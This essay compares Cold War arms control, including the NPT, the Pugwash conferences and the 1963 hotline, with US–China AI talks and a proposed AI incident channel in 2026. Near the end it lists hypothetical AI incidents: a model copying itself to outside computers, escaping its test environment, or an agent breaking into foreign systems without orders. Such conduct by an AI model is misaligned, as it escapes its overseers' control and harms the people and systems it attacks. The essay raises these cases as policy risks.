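Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty recognizes five of them as nuclear powers. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Comparing today's total with Kennedy's number makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because he was warning about a world without controls, not making a careful forecast. West Germany and Japan also had less need for the bomb because the United States had promised to defend them,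 and many other members had little interest in it. Still, the treaty has 191 parties, and nearly all the countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons have kept their word.

The nuclear powers have made less progress on the disarmament they promised in Article VI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* points out that every nuclear-armed state is modernizing its arsenal while the pressure for restraint falls on countries such as Iran. At the NPT's five-yearly review conference in spring 2026, the UN's disarmament chief told the nuclear powers it was "simply wrong" to expect others to keep their side of the bargain regardless.

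The conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States had insisted on a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards.

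Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, treats this as a deadlock over a single regional issue, like the earlier two. BASIC thinks the whole bargain is breaking down, and the drafts partly support that view. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth draft no longer included criticism of growing arsenals or a call for a successor to New START. Even without the dispute over Iran, the members would have agreed to little on disarmament. The treaty's obligations still remain in force despite the conference's failure.

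### Whom would Washington and Beijing keep out?

In AI, the third parties that worry the US and Chinese governments are mainly terrorists and criminals. Wasil and colleagues note that the two countries were among more than 20 that acknowledged the danger of people deliberately misusing advanced AI at a British summit in 2023. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the leaders had agreed to official talks on AI. The shared interest looks real, since a criminal with a powerful hacking tool could attack banks in either country.

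But companies in both countries are giving away strong models. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produced, and run it on their own machines. Users can also remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. Almost all Chinese models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, and the United States does not restrict open models.

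Washington cannot keep strong models from third parties without Beijing's help. Beijing needs Washington too, because if Chinese companies stopped publishing, anyone could still download American models. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, this looks like a case for collusion, but both governments currently think they gain by spreading their own models. MacCarthy and Schonander write that China publishes its models in the hope of building them into technology at home and abroad, and they expect Beijing to see any American pressure to stop as an attempt to hold China back. The Trump administration's own AI plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value".

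The superpowers were in a similar position in the 1950s, when each saw advantages in sharing nuclear weapons with chosen clients, and they later reconsidered. A serious attack using an open-weight model might lead Washington and Beijing to reconsider too. But they would be starting from a worse position, because the superpowers could choose which governments to help and could stop helping them, whereas anyone can copy a published model and nobody can recall it.

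The United States also wants to keep China out. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, its vulnerability-finding model, from the public but gave selected organizations access to strengthen their defenses. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In June the US government ordered restrictions on foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. It soon lifted them for Fable, but as of July it still limited Mythos to approved American users. It also restricts China's access to advanced chips.

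By 1968 the Soviet Union had long had the bomb, so the two superpowers could treat each other as fellow nuclear powers. But Washington still hopes to keep China behind in AI. A joint limit on open-weight models would also hurt China more, because its companies would lose their main way of winning foreign users and their American competitors would benefit. Such a limit would fail McDonnell's condition that neither side should expect the other to gain more.

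Only half of the NPT's design would carry over to an AI agreement. Terrorists will not sign a promise like the one in Article II or let inspectors in, so the agreement would have to rely on something like Article I, with each government stopping its own companies from handing over dangerous models. This might be easier to enforce in one respect, since only a few companies can train such models and most of them are in the two countries. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering other countries safe AI applications as a reason to join, as the IAEA does with civilian nuclear technology, but that offer is worth less to a country that can already download a strong model for free.

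The 1966 compromise suggests a narrower approach, since the superpowers left NATO's existing arrangements alone and ruled out only the step that Moscow feared most. Washington and Beijing could similarly leave most open-weight models alone and agree not to let companies publish any that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep any restrictions on open models out of the talks for now, and want experts from both sides to work on making the models safer.

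## Pugwash and other contacts between scientists

The cooperation between experts that MacCarthy and Schonander want has a Cold War precedent in the Pugwash conferences. American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons there without formally representing their governments, which diplomats call unofficial dialogue or track two. Admirers of Pugwash say it helped persuade Soviet leaders to limit missile defenses. There is good evidence that the Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds, but much less evidence that those scientists changed their government's policy.

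### The manifesto and the first conferences

On July 9, 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto in London that he had signed with Albert Einstein and nine other scientists. They warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and urged scientists to meet to discuss what to do. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Kraft and Sachse (2020) describe how Russell, a staunch anti-communist, prepared the manifesto with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. Russell also sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. Skobeltsyn sent a friendly reply, which the party leadership had approved, but asked for a meeting to edit the text. No meeting took place, and no Soviet scientist signed.

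In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who had an estate there, paid for the meeting. The organizers invited people as individuals, kept the discussions private and published a statement afterward. A 1962 conference in London had 175 participants. Joseph Rotblat, the British physicist who ran the organization, liked to say that the participants represented "nobody but ourselves", but Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, found that this was often untrue.

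According to Fabian Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020), a study of Soviet archives, the party leadership approved all four Soviet delegates to the first Pugwash conference, in Nova Scotia. Their leader, the chemist Alexander Topchiev, was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a former deputy minister who sometimes reported directly to Khrushchev. The delegation's translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of instructions, including one to bring up Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched six months earlier.

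In October 1956 Russell asked Topchiev about the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days before. Topchiev answered carefully that it was hard to say, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. Yet in his report on the first conference, he told the Academy that scientists with different political convictions could "find a common language". Lüscher thinks that men like Topchiev were loyal to both the party and their foreign colleagues, and chose their words so that both would let them continue.

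The American participants had government connections too, and were more afraid of publicity. The organizers planned a conference in Moscow for April 1960 but had to postpone it twice, first because too few suitable Americans accepted and then because several withdrew during that year's presidential campaign. Jerome Wiesner, a professor at MIT, told his Soviet and British colleagues that Americans who went "might be attacked at home", according to notes that Carola Sachse quotes in *Patronage Impossible* (2020). The conference opened in late November, after Kennedy had won the election. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow traveled to Moscow and soon became advisers to Kennedy.

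Sachse argues that such contacts helped keep the test ban negotiations going through the crises of the early 1960s. Wiesner, for example, got to know Yevgeny Fyodorov, who had led the Soviet experts at the Geneva talks of 1958. The contacts may well have helped, but it is hard to find a point where they were decisive. The 1963 treaty became possible when Khrushchev changed his mind about a partial ban.

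### The charge of serving Soviet propaganda

Critics in the United States called Pugwash a communist front, and in 1961 a Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff analysis of the conferences. Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

Moscow tried to use Pugwash for propaganda. In August 1957, a month after the first conference, the party's Central Committee accepted Foreign Minister Gromyko's proposal to take advantage of scientists' growing opposition to nuclear tests. It ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash and a large conference in the Soviet Union. Within two weeks officials had collected signatures from 198 scientists in support of the latest Soviet proposal, a test moratorium without inspections. On September 6 more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered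 in Moscow, where a Nobel laureate told them that their government shared their view of nuclear weapons.

Eaton made the problem worse because he was friendly with Khrushchev, received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 and enjoyed talking to reporters. That September the American participants publicly distanced themselves from him. The British government was also suspicious at first but later decided that the conferences were useful. By 1962 the Foreign Office was backing two of them in Britain and trying to influence who attended and what they said. Moscow did much the same with its own delegation, but had more power to insist.

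*Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a conference paper from July 2026, discusses letters of 1975 and 1982 in which the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov criticized Pugwash, objecting to Soviet science diplomacy and to the limits of the East–West dialogue. By 1982 the Soviet authorities were persecuting him, and the second letter never reached the anniversary meeting he wrote it for.

Sakharov spoke freely but had no influence on Soviet leaders, whereas Topchiev followed instructions and could report to Khrushchev. A conference that admitted only independent Soviet scientists would have been more honest, but it probably could not have affected Soviet policy. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found a similar trade-off at the end of the Cold War, when advocates of disarmament had more freedom to promote their ideas in Moscow after 1989 but less success in getting the government to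 adopt them.

### From American physicists to Soviet leaders

The strongest case for Pugwash's influence concerns the ABM Treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista draws on Russian archives and interviews to argue that American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists, who then persuaded their leaders.

The Americans came to Pugwash with an argument they had already worked out, that missile defenses would fail and would speed up the arms race. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), they presented it to Soviet scientists in 1964 and proposed a treaty. Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov later helped persuade the Soviet government. Artsimovich led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, and Millionshchikov was a vice president of the Academy and headed the Soviet Pugwash group.

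Soviet scientists were not easy to convince that each side should leave itself open to retaliation. The idea was unfamiliar because their country's military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Evangelista's most specific evidence of a change of mind concerns Millionshchikov. In January 1964 he seems to have been deeply skeptical of the American argument, but he was more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings he had attended in between.

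Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a letter that a group of Soviet scientists sent to American colleagues in the 1980s. The Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defenses were futile and counterproductive. They had a reason to flatter their American colleagues, since they were asking whether the Americans still opposed missile defense now that Reagan wanted to build one. But together with the evidence about Millionshchikov, the letter makes it very likely that some persuasion took place.

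Much of the contact between scientists happened outside the annual Pugwash conferences. Scientists who had met through Pugwash set up a smaller Soviet-American Disarmament Study group under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. The physicist Richard Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group met at the Soviet Academy. At these meetings the Americans could return to a subject after a skeptical first response.

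Soviet scientists might have come across the argument anyway. Evangelista found that some Soviet citizens turned against missile defense after reading American publications and reasoning on their own. But American articles mostly discussed what was good for the United States. An American whom the Soviet scientists had known for years could explain in person why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union. When Pugwash began, scientists from the two countries had almost nowhere else to have that conversation.

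It is much harder to show that the scientists then influenced Soviet leaders. They and their superiors had the necessary connections, including to Brezhnev and Kosygin, but almost no record survives of what they said. In an interview from Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista said that the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope. He found one document particularly valuable, a report on 15 years of Pugwash from Millionshchikov's papers. But it dates from September 1972, four months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty, and its purpose was to justify continued government support, so Millionshchikov had good reason to emphasize what Pugwash had achieved.

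Surveillance of the Soviet delegation may have helped the American case for limiting missile defenses reach Soviet leaders. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favor of limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and the disagreement attracted the leaders' attention. Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of Doty's group that December. Evangelista also thinks a KGB officer who attended Pugwash may have reported directly to the leadership.

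Soviet policy did change, but American officials and some Soviet diplomats were also pressing for that change. The timing also makes the scientists' influence harder to establish. Kosygin was still objecting to limits on missile defenses in June 1967, three years after the talks that supposedly began to change Soviet views. By the time his government wanted a treaty, near-parity in missiles and doubts about its own defenses gave it other reasons to sign. Soviet officials eventually repeated the American argument about stability, though they may not have believed it.

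How much the scientists mattered depends on what Soviet leaders expected from missile defense around 1970. If their advisers had already told them it would not work, they gave up almost nothing by agreeing to limits and got better relations with Washington in return. They would then probably have signed without Pugwash. If some leaders still hoped for an effective system, they needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists' argument supplied one. The surviving evidence fits both possibilities about equally well. Someone who considers them equally likely should therefore give Pugwash at most an even chance of having been decisive, and rather less after allowing for the missing records.

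Many of the witnesses took part in these contacts or in later ones, as von Hippel did, and people tend to remember their own conversations as important. Kraft and colleagues cite Kissinger's and Gorbachev's praise of Pugwash as a sign that it mattered, but they say its influence is hard to assess. Pugwash attracts attention partly because it may have succeeded, so its record doesn't show how often unofficial dialogues work. The case does make it believable that such dialogues can succeed when well-connected scientists bring their leaders an argument for something the leaders already have other reasons to want.

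### Joint experiments in the 1980s

Contacts between scientists had more visible results under Gorbachev. Von Hippel and colleagues describe the role of Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. In August 1985, five months after taking power, Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests without waiting for the United States, and Reagan declined to join him.

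At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries run seismic stations around the Soviet and American test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. On July 9, American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with equipment to set up three stations around the main Soviet test site, where Khrushchev had refused even one foreign inspection 23 years earlier.

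The scientists repeated this approach with warheads. American negotiators had rejected limits on nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea because they saw no way to distinguish these from conventional missiles without intrusive inspections. In July 1989 Velikhov borrowed a Soviet missile cruiser for a day so that Soviet and American scientists could test their detectors on it. A Soviet instrument on a helicopter detected neutrons from a nuclear warhead 70 meters away.

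The three physicists who give this account took part in the events, but the stations and the warhead measurements are matters of fact, and readers don't have to guess what the physicists said privately to a leader. The political effects came more slowly. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same, but it took another six years to win enough support in the Senate.

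Historians disagree about who deserves the credit for Gorbachev's policies. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, contrasts Evangelista's account with the conservative view that Reagan's military spending forced Gorbachev to change course. Abrams thinks the test moratorium was at least partly the work of scientists and other activists. But Gorbachev also wanted to show that his country was opening up, and the seismic stations helped him do so. The scientists' distinctive contribution was to show that monitoring was practical, which officials on both sides had reasons to doubt or to say they doubted.

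### Telling an enemy how to lock up its weapons

As a precedent for AI, Knight and Singer cite the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about such safeguards at a conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviets would hear of them.

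A coded lock on a bomb makes an accident or a theft less dangerous without making the weapon more destructive. Sharing the general idea also reveals very little, since an engineer who hears that such a lock is possible can start designing one without seeing the American version.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when countries share technology for safeguarding nuclear weapons. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s with later efforts involving China, Pakistan and Russia, and argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sophisticated safeguards require experts from both countries to work together for a long time, because much of the necessary knowledge is not written down. This work can expose secrets about the weapons themselves, so it depends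 on trust between the scientists. American and Russian weapons laboratories built that trust in the 1990s. American and Chinese laboratories had begun to do so, but their exchanges collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of Chinese spying.

Some AI safety knowledge resembles the idea of the lock. One laboratory can tell another that a certain kind of test reveals whether a model will help with a dangerous experiment, and the other can write its own version. Helping a rival build safeguards into a particular model would require much closer cooperation, and the visiting experts might learn how the model works. Training a model to follow its developer's instructions more reliably can make it safer, but unlike adding a lock, it also makes the model a better product and possibly a better weapon.

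### American and Chinese AI experts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the nearest thing to Pugwash in AI. They began in England in October 2023, and participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's leading prize. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Their statement cited cooperation between scientists and governments in the Cold War as a precedent.

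The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a narrower dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its products include a glossary, published in 2024, that explains how experts in each country understand terms that both use. The glossary is a modest achievement, but much can depend on a definition, as scientists found when they argued about seismic magnitudes in 1959.

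Some of the Chinese participants are well placed to reach decision-makers. Fu Ying, who founded the Tsinghua center involved in the talks, is a former vice foreign minister, and Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work. These participants are unlikely to speak as independent critics of their government, but the history of Pugwash suggests that the talks could still be useful. Kraft and colleagues report that in the 1960s Chinese officials chose their country's Pugwash delegates for political reliability, and briefed and debriefed them. Still, no outsider knows what Xi has heard about these dialogues or whether it affected his decisions, just as almost nobody knows what Millionshchikov told Brezhnev.

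It is hard to name a policy that the dialogues have changed. The best candidate is probably the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts had unofficially discussed the danger of handing that decision to a machine, but officials had discussed it too, and neither government was planning to do so. The red lines remain proposals.

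American and Chinese AI researchers also need special conferences less than physicists did in 1957. They read one another's papers, and many Chinese researchers have studied or worked in the United States. A Chinese scientist who wants to know why some Americans fear advanced AI can find the arguments online. Dialogues between the two countries can still let well-connected people test those arguments in private, which was the most valuable thing about Pugwash in 1964.

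Pugwash is harder to compare with AI dialogues because private companies develop most of the leading AI models. Governments owned the nuclear weapons that Pugwash discussed, and many of its scientists had worked on weapons or advised the officials in charge of them. AI companies keep the details of their models from competitors at home as well as from foreigners. A university professor at an AI dialogue may not know how the newest models were trained, and a company employee who knows may not be free to say.

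This secrecy is a smaller obstacle to persuasion than to technical help. The American scientists of 1964 could explain why missile defenses would lead to more missiles without revealing how any warhead worked. Bengio and Yao can likewise discuss the danger of self-improving systems without seeing a company's code. A joint experiment like the one on the Soviet cruiser would be harder, because a company would have to let foreign experts near a model that it may not even show to its customers. Anthropic's refusal to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos suggests that such a request would be turned down today. Velikhov needed one government's permission to bring Americans aboard, but an American scientist wanting to bring Chinese colleagues into an AI laboratory would have to persuade both the company and Washington.

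## What crises did, from the 1963 hotline to the 2026 US–China AI channel

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link, the hotline, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and signed the test ban less than seven weeks later. Enemies can also accept limits without a recent near-disaster, as nothing like Cuba came shortly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the ABM Treaty. Nor does a near-disaster guarantee an agreement. In October 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in divided Berlin while the Soviet Union was conducting a large series of nuclear tests, and this led to no arms control agreement.

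The weaker claim that a crisis makes an agreement more likely could still be right. Some crises probably helped, but others interrupted negotiations that were going well.

### From Cuba to the hotline and the test ban

In mid-October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for several days neither he nor Khrushchev knew whether the other would back down. Both had reason to doubt that they fully controlled their own forces. On October 27 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

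Slow communications had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, and the Soviet government broadcast his final answer on the radio to save time. In December 1962 the United States proposed a direct link between the two governments. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and they signed the agreement on June 20. The link carried typed text because a spoken conversation through interpreters would have been easier to misunderstand and would have given the leaders less time to think.

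The missile crisis led less directly to the test ban. In his reply to Khrushchev on October 28, 1962, Kennedy proposed giving priority to a test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons. The two governments spent the winter arguing over inspections. On June 10, 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy asked Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Three weeks later Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests.

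Fear after the Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to try again, but the proposals already existed. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had been campaigning for a hotline since 1960. The West had also drafted a partial test ban before the crisis, and without that draft the negotiators in Moscow could hardly have finished so quickly.

The Cuban missile crisis explains the hotline better than it explains the test ban. The crisis exposed the problem that the hotline solved, but Khrushchev rejected a partial test ban for eight months afterward. He gained another reason to change his mind in July 1963, when talks in Moscow on the quarrel between the Soviet and Chinese communist parties failed. China opposed the ban, and Khrushchev now had less reason to care. The crisis probably helped the treaty along, but nobody can say whether Khrushchev would have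 signed without it.

Soviet officials also took the crisis as a reason to build more weapons. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to them again, and the Soviet Union built long-range missiles until it caught up. The historian Hal Brands, whom ChinaTalk quotes, stresses instead that Khrushchev's successors behaved less aggressively and that such crises became rarer. Both accounts can be true, because a frightened government may want both more weapons and a better way to talk to its enemy.

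### A spy plane and an invasion

The earlier U-2 incident set arms control back instead. On May 1, 1960, about two weeks before Eisenhower and Khrushchev were to settle the last points of a test ban in Paris, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory. American officials claimed that a weather plane had gone off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive, and Eisenhower took responsibility for the flights and defended them. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology, did not get one and left. Diplomats continued to discuss a test ban in Geneva, but the deal expected in Paris was lost.

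According to ChinaTalk, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) that the shootdown alone need not have done this much damage. She thinks Khrushchev wanted better relations and would have pursued them even after the incident if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted how easily the United States could spy on him. Khrushchev said he had felt "impotent." ChinaTalk adds that Eisenhower had an election to think about, with his vice president, Richard Nixon, running to succeed him and Kennedy accusing the administration of letting American strength decline. Barnhart's argument is plausible, but it depends on what Khrushchev would have done at a summit that never properly began. He may also have doubted that he would get what he wanted in Paris and taken the chance to leave.

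Eight years after the spy plane incident broke up the Paris summit, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the strategic arms talks. The two governments had planned to announce on August 21, 1968, that President Johnson would visit the Soviet Union to open the talks. Soviet and allied troops invaded the night before, and Johnson canceled the announcement. Nixon then won the presidency and was in no hurry to start, so the talks didn't begin until November 1969.

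The delay may have done lasting harm. The United States made its first test flights of missiles with multiple warheads in August 1968, the month of the invasion, and began deploying them in 1970. A ban on these missiles would have been easier to negotiate before testing had gone far, although the Pentagon would have resisted it even then. A fifteen-month delay would be much more serious in AI, since companies release several generations of models in that time.

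The loss of a U-2 wrecked a summit in 1960, but when another was shot down in 1962 and its pilot killed, the two sides reached a settlement the next day. The outcomes differed because in 1962 both leaders feared a war that neither wanted, and the shootdown suggested that their subordinates might start one anyway. In 1960 and 1968 war did not seem close. One government had deliberately done something that outraged the other, and the injured side would have looked weak if it had carried on as before.

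A crisis that humiliates one side can still lead to cooperation. Kennedy's promise to remove missiles from Turkey stayed secret, so Khrushchev looked like the loser over Cuba, but he still signed the test ban in 1963. His colleagues held Cuba against him when they removed him in 1964. Shared fear is not enough to produce cooperation, since both sides were also frightened over Berlin in 1961. With so few cases, we can say only that a crisis seems more likely to help if both governments see the same danger, can blame it partly on accident, and already have a proposal that would reduce it.

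### Agreements about accidents

The hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. Johnson and Kosygin first used it in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson sent aircraft toward it and used the line to tell Kosygin why. Without that message, Soviet commanders who saw American planes take off toward a war zone might have misjudged their purpose.

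In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. It came out of the strategic arms talks, not out of a particular crisis. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of:

- an accident or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war;
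- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if this could lead to war;
- planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.

The incidents-at-sea agreement of May 1972 followed years of dangerous encounters between US and Soviet warships, including two collisions in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days in 1967. It barred ships from pointing their guns at each other in mock attacks or shining searchlights at each other's bridges. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting through most of the hostile early 1980s.

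None of these agreements required inspections or required either side to give up weapons. They were useful because neither government wanted a war to start by mistake, but they could not help when one side wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, sixteen years after the two navies had agreed on how to avoid collisions, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

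A channel is also useless if one side won't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington wanted a channel as a precaution for such moments, but Beijing may have thought that taking the call would be a concession that excused the shootdown.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing about AI

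The American and Chinese governments have officially discussed AI several times since 2024. Each government usually publishes its own account, and American officials have sometimes described agreements that are not in the written accounts.

| Occasion | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Separate summaries, no commitments | |
| Biden and Xi in Peru, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | |
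| Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | It will aim to keep powerful models from nonstate actors |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for human control of AI | Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI |

The US and Chinese governments first met on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and finds no substantive agreement in the public record. The nuclear statement followed in November, and then official talks on AI risks stopped until 2026.

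After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to resume talks on AI, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not say what the talks would cover. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wanted the two countries to exchange reports of safety incidents and methods for testing models. But she warned that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US."

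US and Chinese officials met in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations. Because the dialogue is tied to trade, a dispute over tariffs or chip exports could suspend it, much as the invasion of Czechoslovakia suspended the arms talks.

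At the end of the visit, each government published a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh, saying that the two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI," with another session in November. Separately, their armed forces were to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American list also included the dialogue and the channel. The White House added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list called it AI.

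Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (actually a pair of teletype machines). Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. By November 11, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

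Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI only in Xi's appeal for closer communication about its risks and for keeping it "under human control." Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

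The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions. In one, humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. Xinhua's account contains neither version. Bessent may well have described the conversation fairly, but there was no text for a Chinese officer to consult, or for an American official to cite if China broke its promise.

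### Confidence-building without arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan, a scholar of security policy, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not slow either country's work on AI or change which of them is ahead, and they contain nothing to verify or enforce. But they might make each side's conduct clearer to the other and reduce the danger that an accident escalates.

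A hotline counts as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's broad definition, but not under Lonergan's narrower one, which requires a limit on something. The difference is partly about words, but it matters when people cite the new channel as proof that Washington and Beijing can make a deal. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to accept limits. The 1963 hotline did not show that the superpowers could accept limits on their weapons either. The test ban was the first real evidence of that.

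Lonergan thinks both governments have reason to want such measures even as they compete. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins," and China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place. But both countries are also building AI into their armed forces, and in 2021 China warned that military uses of AI could worsen strategic miscalculation. A similar mix of rivalry and shared fear produced the agreements of the early 1970s.

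The 1971 accidents agreement named the events that required a warning, and it could serve as a model for the US–China AI channel, which so far has only the word "incidents." A comparable list might include a model that copies itself to outside computers, or an AI agent that breaks into systems in the other country without orders. This list would be harder to write than the 1971 one, because both superpowers knew what a nuclear detonation was, whereas AI companies regularly find models doing things the companies did not intend, most of them harmless. Recipients will stop paying attention if the threshold for a warning is too low, but the warning will come too late if it is too high.

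A warning can also reveal secrets. If an American official tells Beijing that a model escaped its test environment, Beijing learns how capable the model is and perhaps where its developer's defenses are weak. This transparency–security trade-off gives each government a reason to wait until it is sure, and by then the warning may be much less useful.

The 1963 hotline connected the Pentagon and Moscow, close to people who could command the forces involved. But private companies run most of the leading AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where officials with authority cannot evaluate the models and those who understand them often lack authority. An official who receives a Chinese alert about an American company's AI agent may not know whom to call.

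### The accidents of 2026

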